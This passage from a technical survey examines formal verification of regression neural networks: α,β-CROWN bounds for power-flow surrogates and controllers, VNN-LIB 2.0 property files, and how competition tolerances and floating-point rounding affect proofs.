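| Surrogate models | standard networks and DeepONets | one per uncertain quantity | output range | none | interval versions of the networks, losses and training data |

### Limits on a power grid

As in the GenBaB experiment, the networks replace a solver for AC optimal power flow. Their inputs are the active and reactive demand at every load. The smallest grid has 57 buses (connection points) and 42 loads, so its network has 84 inputs. The network for the largest grid, with 793 buses, has 1,006 inputs. Each demand can vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. Halving every input of the smallest network once would produce about $2 \times 10^{25}$ boxes. Giraud and colleagues instead describe using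 β-CROWN and GenBaB to split on ReLUs and on nonlinear steps in the power equations.

Two network designs differ in what a verifier can check because they output different quantities. A "power network" outputs generator settings, and a conventional solver then computes the voltages and line flows. The solver iterates until it converges, so bound propagation has no fixed sequence of operations to work through, and α,β-CROWN can bound only the generator settings. A "voltage network" outputs the voltage at every bus, and ordinary formulas give the remaining quantities. This makes every limit verifiable, but the formulas add squares and products to the function being verified.

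α,β-CROWN's verdict on a threshold doesn't give the size of the worst violation, so Giraud and colleagues wrote a halving search around it. Their search treats a timeout like a counterexample and moves on to a higher threshold. Suppose the true maximum is 1 and the search starts between 0 and 8. If the verifier times out at 4, proves 6 and times out at 5, the search returns 6. That is a valid upper limit, but the final interval, from 5 to 6, doesn't contain the true maximum.

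The table shows their results for the voltage network's worst violation of a limit on active power generation. The values are per-unit, meaning multiples of a reference value. "Penalty" is a term in the training loss that penalises the worst violation CROWN can't rule out.

| Grid | Worst of 5,000 test cases, no penalty | Proved limit, no penalty | Worst of 5,000 test cases, penalty | Proved limit, penalty |
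|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the worst test case and the proved limit. For the 793-bus network trained without the penalty, this range is 0.75 to 3,820, which is too wide to be useful to a grid operator. With the penalty, it is 0.76 to 4.66. The penalty hardly changed the violations in the test cases, and on the 57-bus grid they got worse. It therefore probably helped mainly by making the networks easier to bound, although it may also have removed rare violations that the test cases missed. On the 118-bus grid, the proved limit is 2.32 and the true worst case is at least 1.48, so splitting could not lower the limit below 1.48.

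Giraud and colleagues say they verified all operational constraints, meaning they proved a limit on every kind of violation, though most of those limits aren't zero. The voltage network's line-flow violations disappeared on the 57-bus grid, but on the 793-bus grid the proven limit on how far a voltage can fall outside its permitted range is still 0.35, or about a third of the nominal voltage. For the power network, they report that generator violations fell by 55% or more, but their table gives about 45% on two of the four grids. Some searches were cut short by time limits of 100 or 300 seconds, so longer runs might tighten the results.

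### How the penalty makes a network easier to bound

Two networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds. For example, a pair of cancelling neurons leaves a relaxation error, while a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output without one. Including the bound in the training loss favours weights with less of this error.

The loss needs a bound at every training step, so Giraud and colleagues use plain CROWN without tuning the slopes. They also simplify the power equations. A voltage with real part $r$ and imaginary part $i$ has magnitude $\sqrt{r^2 + i^2}$, which they replace with an upper limit made of simpler operations:

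$$\sqrt{r^2 + i^2} \;\le\; \max(|r|, |i|) + (\sqrt{2} - 1)\min(|r|, |i|).$$

This overestimates the magnitude by at most about 8%. The products of voltage and current that give power get constant upper and lower limits based on the range of each factor. These simplifications apply only during training, and α,β-CROWN uses the original equations in the final verification.

Products have tighter bounds when their factors have narrow ranges, so Giraud and colleagues train the network in stages. For the first 50 passes through the data, the network learns only from examples and the usual penalties. They then penalise the worst voltages and currents, and add the worst generator violations after pass 300, once those ranges have narrowed. At pass 500 they set half of the weights to zero, which tightens the bounds further.

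Training the voltage network for the 793-bus grid this way took 28.3 hours instead of 19.9. The network also became worse at delivering the reactive power that individual loads demand, with the average match falling from 81.7% to 72.0%. The total reactive imbalance reached 2.5%, above the 1% that Giraud and colleagues consider acceptable.

Short, low-impedance lines are a further obstacle because a small voltage difference drives a large current through them. In one example from the study, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50. Bounds widen by the same factor, so a tight bound on the network's outputs can still give a useless bound on a line flow.

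Giraud and colleagues also narrowed the range of demands to see how the proved limits changed. For the power networks, nearly all violations shrank to almost nothing. For the voltage networks, large violations remained even in very small regions, which they attribute to loose relaxations and limited computing time. Bound propagation has no relaxation error for a single set of demands, so if the violations persist as the region shrinks to that point, this explanation is incomplete and some of the violations are real. That would be consistent with the test cases.

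### Controllers, physics and certificates in one function

Control problems usually have far fewer inputs. The input is the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and the verifier has to consider the controller together with the physics. Let $\pi$ be the controller, $f$ the rule that gives the next state, and $V$ a Lyapunov function, which should fall at every step until the machine settles. In its simplest form, the claim to prove is

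$$h(x) = V(x) - V\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) > 0.$$

$V$ is often a neural network too, and it appears twice in this formula, so $h$ is a much longer computation than the controller alone. Li and colleagues pass all of $h$ to α,β-CROWN as a single function.

For example, suppose a controller halves a system's single state variable $x$ at every step, and let $V(x) = x^2$. The true decrease in $V$ is $h(x) = \tfrac34 x^2$, but the verifier relaxes the two squares separately. Over the range from −1 to 1, the tangent at the midpoint gives $x^2 \ge 0$ and the chord gives $(x/2)^2 \le 1/4$, so the lower bound on $h$ is −0.25 and the proof fails. Splitting the range into smaller boxes tightens the bound. Between 1/2 and 1, the same method gives a lower bound of 0.125, which proves the decrease there. Between 0 and 1/2 it gives −0.0625, so the proof still fails on that interval.

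A box that touches zero never passes, because the machine is at rest at zero and $V$ can't fall any further. But each halving divides the shortfall by four, and the tutorial's main example allows a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. After nine halvings of the range from 0 to 1, the bound for the box next to zero is about $-9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is within that tolerance. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues exclude a small region around the resting point from the decrease condition.

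The example also shows why the tutorial relies on input splitting. One cut in the range of $x$ tightens the relaxations of both squares, and in a real system it tightens those of the controller, the physics and both copies of $V$ together. It also fixes the state of more ReLUs. An activation split removes the relaxation error at only one step of this long computation. Input splitting also suits graphics processors, which handle large batches of boxes well. These reasons are sensible for systems with two to six state variables, but Li and colleagues don't test input splitting against activation splitting. A proof can still be slow when there are few inputs, and one of the Clip-and-Verify drone experiments involved a billion subproblems.

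Other control questions take the same form but can have more inputs. Reachability analysis bounds each coordinate of the next state and then repeats the calculation from the resulting box, so the number of inputs stays the same while the errors accumulate, as in ARCH-COMP. Contraction, which means that nearby trajectories approach each other, must be checked for every state and every small displacement from it, so a system with six state variables has 12 inputs. Halving the range of each input once produces 4,096 boxes, compared with 64 for the state variables alone. Each variable for an outside disturbance, such as wind, adds another input.

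In planning problems, the inputs are the control actions. The engineer wants the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective summed over the next few steps, and α,β-CROWN can search for it by treating the objective as a function of all the actions. Ten steps with two control signals make 20 inputs. With that many, input splitting is much harder to justify than in a stability proof, unless gradient search finds a good plan early and the bounds rule out most of the boxes.

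Li and colleagues also recommend training with bounds, and they split inputs during training too. Their method divides the state space into boxes, penalises the network wherever a bound fails, and splits a box in two if training can't fix the failure. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the resulting system was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

### Regions that aren't boxes

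α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but the set of states from which a machine settles safely is rarely a box. The usual choice is the region where $V(x)$ is below some level $\rho$, which may be round or irregular. Requiring $V$ to fall everywhere in a surrounding box $B$ is too strict, and Li and colleagues warn that it often fails even when the Lyapunov function is valid. They therefore use an "or" condition to exclude the states outside the region, and ask the verifier to prove, for every $x$ in $B$,

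$$\big(V \text{ falls and the next state is in } B\big) \quad\text{or}\quad V(x) \ge \rho.$$

For six state variables, this amounts to 13 separate claims, each with the same exception. One claim is that $V$ falls, and the other 12 are that the next state stays within the limits of the box. Input splitting suits this form well because a small box entirely outside the region passes as soon as the verifier proves that $V$ is at least $\rho$ throughout it.

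Song and colleagues still use a box but change the coordinates that define it. They start from a finished controller, as a certification authority would, and look for a forward-invariant set, a set of states that the system can never leave. If a verifier proves that every state in a box leads to a state in the same box, the box is such a set. However, a stable system may have no suitable box in its original coordinates. Suppose each step rotates a two-variable state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. Every state moves closer to zero, but the corner (1, 1) of a square centered at zero moves to (0, 1.27), outside the square. A circle around zero is forward-invariant, but the square is not, so no verifier can prove that it is.

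Song and colleagues therefore train an invertible neural network, which converts states to new coordinates and back without losing information. They fix a box in the new coordinates, from −1 to 1 in each direction, and training adjusts the conversion until states in the box stay there. Training follows sample states for three steps and penalises those that leave a slightly smaller box, which gives the verifier some margin. α,β-CROWN then has to prove that each coordinate of the next state stays within 1 of zero, which is an ordinary tolerance property. The function to verify converts the state back to the original coordinates, applies the controller and the physics, and converts the result to the new coordinates. The procedure uses α,β-CROWN's search as a ready-made component. It supplies the function, the input box, the output limits and a time limit, but does not choose how to split.

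The method succeeded for all 45 controllers tested: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a cart that balances a pole and five for an aircraft that takes off vertically. An older method found no invariant set for any of them, but it was designed to adjust the controller too, and Song and colleagues had to switch that feature off. The success rate is also a poor guide to speed, because they set the time limit high enough that no proof reached it.

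For the aircraft, the proved sets have volumes between 0.008 and 0.013, about 0.02% of the volume of the box that domain experts had suggested (51.2). Yet in three of the six directions, a typical set is wider than the experts' box. It also fills only about 0.3% of the smallest box around it, so it must be thin and slanted or curved. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a starting state is safe by checking each variable against a range, and has to run the state through the invertible network.

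The proof covers the state only at the moments when the controller acts. To rule out an unsafe state between those moments, the engineer must also bound how far the machine can move before the next action. Song and colleagues explain how to add this bound and note that it shrinks as the controller acts more often.

### Bounds on a substitute for a physical model

In engineering design, the inputs are often uncertain rather than changing. A manufacturer may know that a material's stiffness lies in some interval and want the resulting range of stress. Finding that range with a simulator takes two searches at every point of the structure, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. For 10,000 points, 100 sets of input intervals and 50 steps per search, this takes 100 million simulations.

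A surrogate model, a network trained to imitate the simulator, reduces the computation per evaluation but not the number of evaluations. Faza and colleagues use auto_LiRPA to bound the surrogate's output directly, with interval arithmetic or CROWN. They describe no splitting. They compare this approach with networks that learn to output both ends of the range and with networks whose weights are intervals. They report that these direct methods are much more efficient than repeated searches and can estimate the ranges accurately.

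For problems that cover a whole structure, Faza and colleagues use a DeepONet. One part of this network takes the values of an uncertain function, such as a load along a beam, at sample points, and another part takes a position and a time. The network multiplies the outputs of the two parts in pairs and adds the results. The position and time are known exactly, so each product has one fixed factor and adds no relaxation error. auto_LiRPA can therefore bound a standard DeepONet without changes to its design. However, Faza and colleagues found that CROWN needs far more memory than interval arithmetic, so an engineer may have to accept looser bounds on a large problem.

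These bounds are guaranteed only for the surrogate. If the true stress ranges from 0 to 1 and the surrogate's from 0.05 to 0.9, then bounds of 0 and 0.95 are correct for the surrogate but exclude true stresses above 0.95. Splitting would make this worse by tightening the bounds toward the surrogate's range. To get a safe limit for the physical system, the engineer also needs a bound on the surrogate's error, and must subtract it from the lower bound and add it to the upper bound.

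Faza and colleagues train the surrogate so that its propagated bounds match known physical ranges, which narrows this gap but doesn't guarantee that it closes. Where an underestimate is dangerous, they suggest a loss that penalises it more heavily:

$$e^{a(y - \hat y)} - a(y - \hat y) - 1,$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ the prediction and $a$ a positive number. With $a = 2$, an underestimate of 0.5 scores 0.72 and an overestimate of the same size scores 0.37. This pushes the upper bound upwards, as intended. The same loss would also push the lower bound upwards, which is the unsafe direction, so a two-sided tolerance would need a negative $a$ for the lower end.

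### Images and other inputs with too many coordinates

A load sampled at 100 points and an image both have too many inputs for input splitting. MATLAB's example for a network that estimates the angle of a handwritten digit computes bounds without splitting, which can be enough if each pixel changes very little.

The cgan benchmark from VNN-COMP shows how to verify image regression over a larger region. The verifier bounds the network that generates the picture from five numbers together with the network that estimates the distance, so the free inputs are those five numbers rather than the pixels. Input splitting can then divide the ranges of the five numbers, however many pixels the picture has. The guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so a real photograph with an unfamiliar shadow may fall outside it.

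A similar change of inputs might help with the power grid. Giraud and colleagues generated their demand data with a correlation of 0.75 between loads, but their verification box allows every load to vary independently, including combinations that hardly ever occur. If a few regional factors determined most of the demand, a verifier could split those factors instead of up to 1,006 inputs. The engineer would then have to allow for the part of each load that the factors don't explain.

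## Explanations for thinner regression support, and how well they hold

Whether regression support is thinner depends on what an engineer needs from a verifier. Any tool that can bound a single number can check a limit on an output, and the leading tools at VNN-COMP solved a larger share of continuous-output problems than of classification problems. But MATLAB offers splitting in its function for classifiers and not in its function for regression, and many tools don't document a way to get an output range. So the methods for proving a limit seem adequate, but the interfaces engineers use to reach them lag behind.

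### What is adequate and what lags

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness without mentioning classes. A small change to the input may change the output by at most a chosen amount, which for a single output is a tolerance property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) starts from classifiers but reduces the task to proving that certain outputs are never negative. The reduced task has the same form whether the numbers began as class scores or temperatures.

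The case that regression support lags has to rest on other evidence. Some regression properties compare an output with something other than a constant. For example, an engineer may want an output to stay near a sloping line, or to rise whenever a particular input rises. Other properties have no threshold because the engineer wants to know the output's range. MATLAB's robustness function takes a label, so a classifier's user can call it directly, but a regression user has to add a layer to the network first.

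None of these gaps exists because a bounding method works only for classification. A good explanation therefore has to account for the missing interfaces rather than for any difficulty in verifying regression networks.

### How much attention classifiers get

Researchers generally say that classifier robustness dominates the field, but they offer little data. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) call adversarial robustness the most frequently examined property, citing a 2023 report on VNN-COMP. Nobody seems to have published a count of verification papers by output type. The closest substitute is VNN-COMP's list of benchmarks, which has eleven for classification and six for continuous outputs in the 2026 regular track.

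That ratio mostly reflects what people proposed. In 2026, every benchmark received at least one vote from the participants, so the organisers scored them all. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, several proposers complain that researchers have neglected their subjects, which include generative networks, language processing, object detection and realistic image distortions. No proposer says this about continuous outputs, even though those behind the power-flow and aircraft-maintenance benchmarks explicitly describe their networks as regression models.

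Simple neglect of regression doesn't fit the field's history either. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, researchers first verified networks that act as controllers and later extended verification to robustness around data points. The oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, whose networks output five numerical scores.

Attention may still have shaped the tools in smaller ways. Bassan and colleagues define their method in terms of a classifier's labels and cover regression briefly in an appendix, where the output may deviate by at most a chosen threshold. Szász and colleagues work only with classifiers. A developer who reads such papers might naturally build the label-based function first and give it the most options, but this is a guess, and no developer has given it as a reason.

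### A label supplies the property, but a tolerance needs a reason

Turning a classifier's test set into properties to verify takes little work. Each property states that an image's label stays the same within a given distance of that image. For one VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 such properties, from six classifiers with 10,000 test images each. He had to choose the size of the input region, but no output thresholds.

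A regression user needs to choose both, and the second choice is harder because the correct answer may itself change within the region. Let $y(x)$ be the true value and $T$ the largest error that the application can accept. Suppose the network's error at the reference input $x_0$ is $e$, and the true value changes by at most $c$ within the region. If the tolerance property holds with $\tau$ around $f(x_0)$, then

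$$|f(x) - y(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_0)| + |f(x_0) - y(x_0)| + |y(x_0) - y(x)| \le \tau + e + c.$$

A tolerance of $\tau = T - e - c$ is therefore enough. If a predicted temperature may be wrong by at most 2 degrees, the error at the reference input is 0.7 degrees, and the true temperature varies by at most 0.5 degrees, then $\tau$ is 0.8 degrees. If $e + c$ exceeds $T$, this method can't give the guarantee at any tolerance, and the engineer needs a smaller region or a more accurate network.

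$c$ is hard to determine because the engineer has to get it from knowledge of the physical system. Classification usually assumes that $c$ is zero, because a slight change to a few pixels doesn't turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign. In regression, a tolerance can be tight enough to reject correct behaviour. For example, if the true temperature can change by 0.5 degrees, a network that predicts it perfectly can violate a tolerance of 0.4 degrees.

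The competition's continuous-output benchmarks show how people choose limits in practice.

| Benchmark | Where the output limit comes from |
|---|---|
| linearizenn | a linear model of the controller, plus an allowance for its error |
| nn4sys | an interval of acceptable predictions for each interval of inputs |
| collins-rul-cnn, "if-then" properties | the expected component life for given sensor ranges |
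| cgan | the requested distance, with a slightly wider interval than on the input |
| ml4acopf | adjusted according to whether a simple attack easily found a violation |
| tllverifybench | a random number, chosen with the help of sampled outputs |

In the most telling entry, ml4acopf, the proposers want to know whether the worst violation of a power grid's constraints is acceptable, yet they tuned the thresholds with an attack. This produces good test problems for verifiers, but a proof at such a threshold doesn't show that a grid operator could tolerate the violation.

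There is good evidence that regression properties are harder to justify, but they can still be generated in bulk. The collins-rul-cnn benchmark comes with a script that generates robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test points. The monotonicity properties don't need a tolerance, since they only fix the direction in which the output may move.

The choice of tolerance also doesn't explain why a tool would leave out splitting. An engineer who can't name a tolerance in advance needs a tight output range even more, and a single bound computation without splitting often gives a loose one.

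### Writing a tolerance as a search for counterexamples

Once the engineer has a tolerance, the property has to go into a file. Take the saturating signal $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ with $x$ between −1 and 2, and the claim that $f$ stays within 0.7 of 0.5. The output must then lie between −0.2 and 1.2. VNN-LIB describes a counterexample, so the engineer has to negate the claim. In version 2.0, after a line that gives the version number, the file looks like this:

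```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float64 [1])
  (declare-output Y float64 [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (or (<= Y[0] -0.2) (>= Y[0] 1.2)))
```

The true range of $f$ is 0 to 1, so no input satisfies all three assertions. The answer is "unsatisfiable", which means the property holds.

The negation is easy to get wrong. If the engineer writes "and" instead of "or", the file specifies an output that is both at most −0.2 and at least 1.2. No number meets both conditions, so a sound and complete verifier will return "unsatisfiable" for every network, and the engineer will mistake this for a proof. Forgetting to negate does less harm. The verifier then searches for an output inside the permitted band, finds one immediately, and reports a violation for a good network.

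Cordeiro and colleagues list this manual negation among the weaknesses of VNN-LIB. It isn't specific to regression, because specifying robustness for a ten-class classifier requires the same "or" with nine alternatives. Classifier files are also often far longer. One robustness file for a network with 792 inputs has a couple of thousand lines, whereas a tolerance property with five inputs fits in about a dozen.

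Two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users state a property for all inputs, much as they would on paper, and translate it for the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate both languages with robustness properties of an image classifier.

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left out and what 2.0 adds

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field treated specification languages as secondary to algorithms. The origin of VNN-LIB 2.0 fits that description, since two master's students drafted it, working with the original VNN-LIB team. Daggitt asked the community to comment on the draft in July 2025 (*Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*) and announced the finished standard that December (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). The 2026 competition was the first to use it.

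*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes several flaws in the old version, which assumed one network with one input array and one output array. The old version had no formal grammar, so developers wrote tools that accepted incompatible variants. It also didn't define precisely what a file meant, or let users specify whether a property was about exact real numbers or floating-point ones.

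Two regression benchmarks needed workarounds for limitations of VNN-LIB. In linearizenn, the permitted output band slopes with the input. Its proposers write that a limitation of VNN-LIB led them to add a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer. The ml4acopf benchmark puts all its constraint formulas inside the network because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. Several verifiers then solved most of the problems, but the workarounds took effort that a robustness property for a classifier doesn't need.

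Version 2.0 can state the sloping band directly. To require that the saturating signal stay within 0.6 of the line $x/2$, the last assertion becomes

```
(assert (or (<= Y[0] (- (* 0.5 X[0]) 0.6))
            (>= Y[0] (+ (* 0.5 X[0]) 0.6))))
```

The power-flow formulas still have to stay inside the network, because the grammar provides addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sines.

It is unclear how much of this arithmetic is new. Ladner and colleagues count it among the additions, but Roy and colleagues, who developed the new version, say that its arithmetic operations are the same as before. Both may be right, since without a formal grammar, a sum in an assertion could have been allowed in principle but unreadable to most tools.

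The clearer gain is in properties that compare two runs. A file can now declare a second network as equal to the first, give it its own input, and limit the difference between the two outputs. This covers global robustness, monotonicity, and checks that a compressed network's output agrees with the original's within a tolerance. Previously, users had to merge the networks into one file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the merged network isn't the one deployed.

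Benchmark authors adopted version 2.0 of the format faster than tool developers did. In 2026, every regular benchmark still had a version 1.0 file, but four of the six benchmarks in the extended track, with 200 of its 245 instances, came only in version 2.0. Two of those four are variants of ACAS Xu labelled "monotonic" and "isomorphic". Only six of the 13 tools appear in the extended track's ranking, and some of them may have earned points only on the two benchmarks that kept version 1.0.

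Neither version of VNN-LIB lets a user ask for a maximum. A file consists of declarations and assertions, and users can only ask whether some input satisfies them. This may be one reason tools built around VNN-LIB don't advertise output ranges, although none of their developers says so. This limit can't explain the gap in MATLAB, where the regression function takes input limits directly and already returns a range.

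### Do rounding errors affect regression more?

After VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine and not on another. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the report would therefore give two sets of results, one with zero tolerance and one with a small tolerance. The change in tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place in the overall ranking.

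In earlier competitions, the organisers had accepted counterexamples that violated the file's constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a property that holds exactly may fail once the constraints are looser. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right. Since 2026, only the output gets the allowance of $10^{-4}$, and the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. For the claim $f(x) < 1.2$, the rule works like this:

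| Output when the organisers rerun the network | Points for the counterexample | Effect on a tool that claimed a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20005 | 10 | loses 150 points |
| 1.19995 | 10 | none |
| 1.19980 | −150 | none |

The allowance is absolute, so its meaning depends on the output's units. An allowance of $10^{-4}$ is 10 centimetres if the output is a distance in kilometres, but a tenth of a millimetre if the distance is in metres. Class scores have the same problem in principle, but multiplying all of them by 1,000 doesn't change any label.

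Fixing the software version makes the competition's answers reproducible, but it doesn't make a proof valid on other machines. Szász and colleagues show that a verifier can correctly bound the exact network and still be wrong about the network in use, because computers round after each step and the order of the steps affects the result. In double precision with rounding towards minus infinity, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, whereas $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. They built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Because the networks were designed to mislead verifiers, the result shows that such errors are possible but not how often they occur. The paper's proofs concern plain sums of fixed numbers, so they apply equally to regression and classification.

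In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) generated 225 classification problems whose properties hold by construction and ran five verifiers on them: α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum. Several verifiers reported violations that don't exist, even though the problems involved no deception. Many of these errors appear to come from numerical tolerances, for instance when the input region was 0.999 times the largest size for which the property holds.

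A separate test with regions slightly too large exposed a worse error in one popular verifier, which mishandled output conditions joined by "or" and reported false properties as proved. Its developers have since fixed the bug. A tolerance property contains such an "or", so the bug could in principle have affected regression users, but Troxell and colleagues tested only classifiers.

For an ordinary tolerance property, there is no obvious reason why rounding should affect regression more than classification. It matters in regression when an output is very close to its limit, and in classification when two scores are nearly tied. In both cases, the remedy is to prove a slightly stricter property. If the outputs of the network in use can differ from those of the exact network by at most 0.001, proving a tolerance of 0.799 guarantees one of 0.8. For a classifier, the engineer would prove that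 the winning score leads by more than 0.002, since both scores can be off.

Output ranges are more exposed to rounding errors than classification results. As a halving search narrows in on the true maximum, its last thresholds can be so close to it that rounding decides the answer, whereas a classifier's user meets such a borderline case only by chance. The harm is usually small, because the wrong answer misplaces the end of the range by about the size of the rounding error. It matters most if the engineer uses that end as a hard limit with no margin.

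This comparison is an inference, since none of these studies measured numerical errors separately for regression and classification. There is also no sign that developers left out regression features because of rounding.

### Gaps without a stated reason

Some of the thinner support may be due to unsupported operations in the benchmarks rather than to continuous outputs. The organisers of VNN-COMP label four of the six continuous-output benchmarks "complex", but only the vision transformers among the classification benchmarks. The regression networks are combined with image generators, sigmoids or power equations, which a young tool may not support. Bright, for example, entered only two of the six, and its developers say that it so far handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. That would explain why it skipped nn4sys and ml4acopf, which contain sigmoids, but not why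 it skipped collins-rul-cnn, a convolutional ReLU benchmark. Act entered the vision transformer benchmark but only one of the six continuous-output ones, and its developers give no reason.

MathWorks doesn't explain why its regression function lacks splitting either. The function is older than MATLAB's interface to α,β-CROWN, so the company may have added only the options that fitted the function's existing design. A technical difference could also have played a part. A search for a proof can stop once the property is proved, but a search for a range has no natural end, so someone has to choose a precision or a time limit. This difficulty is minor, since α,β-CROWN's Python interface handles it by refining output bounds until a time limit runs out.
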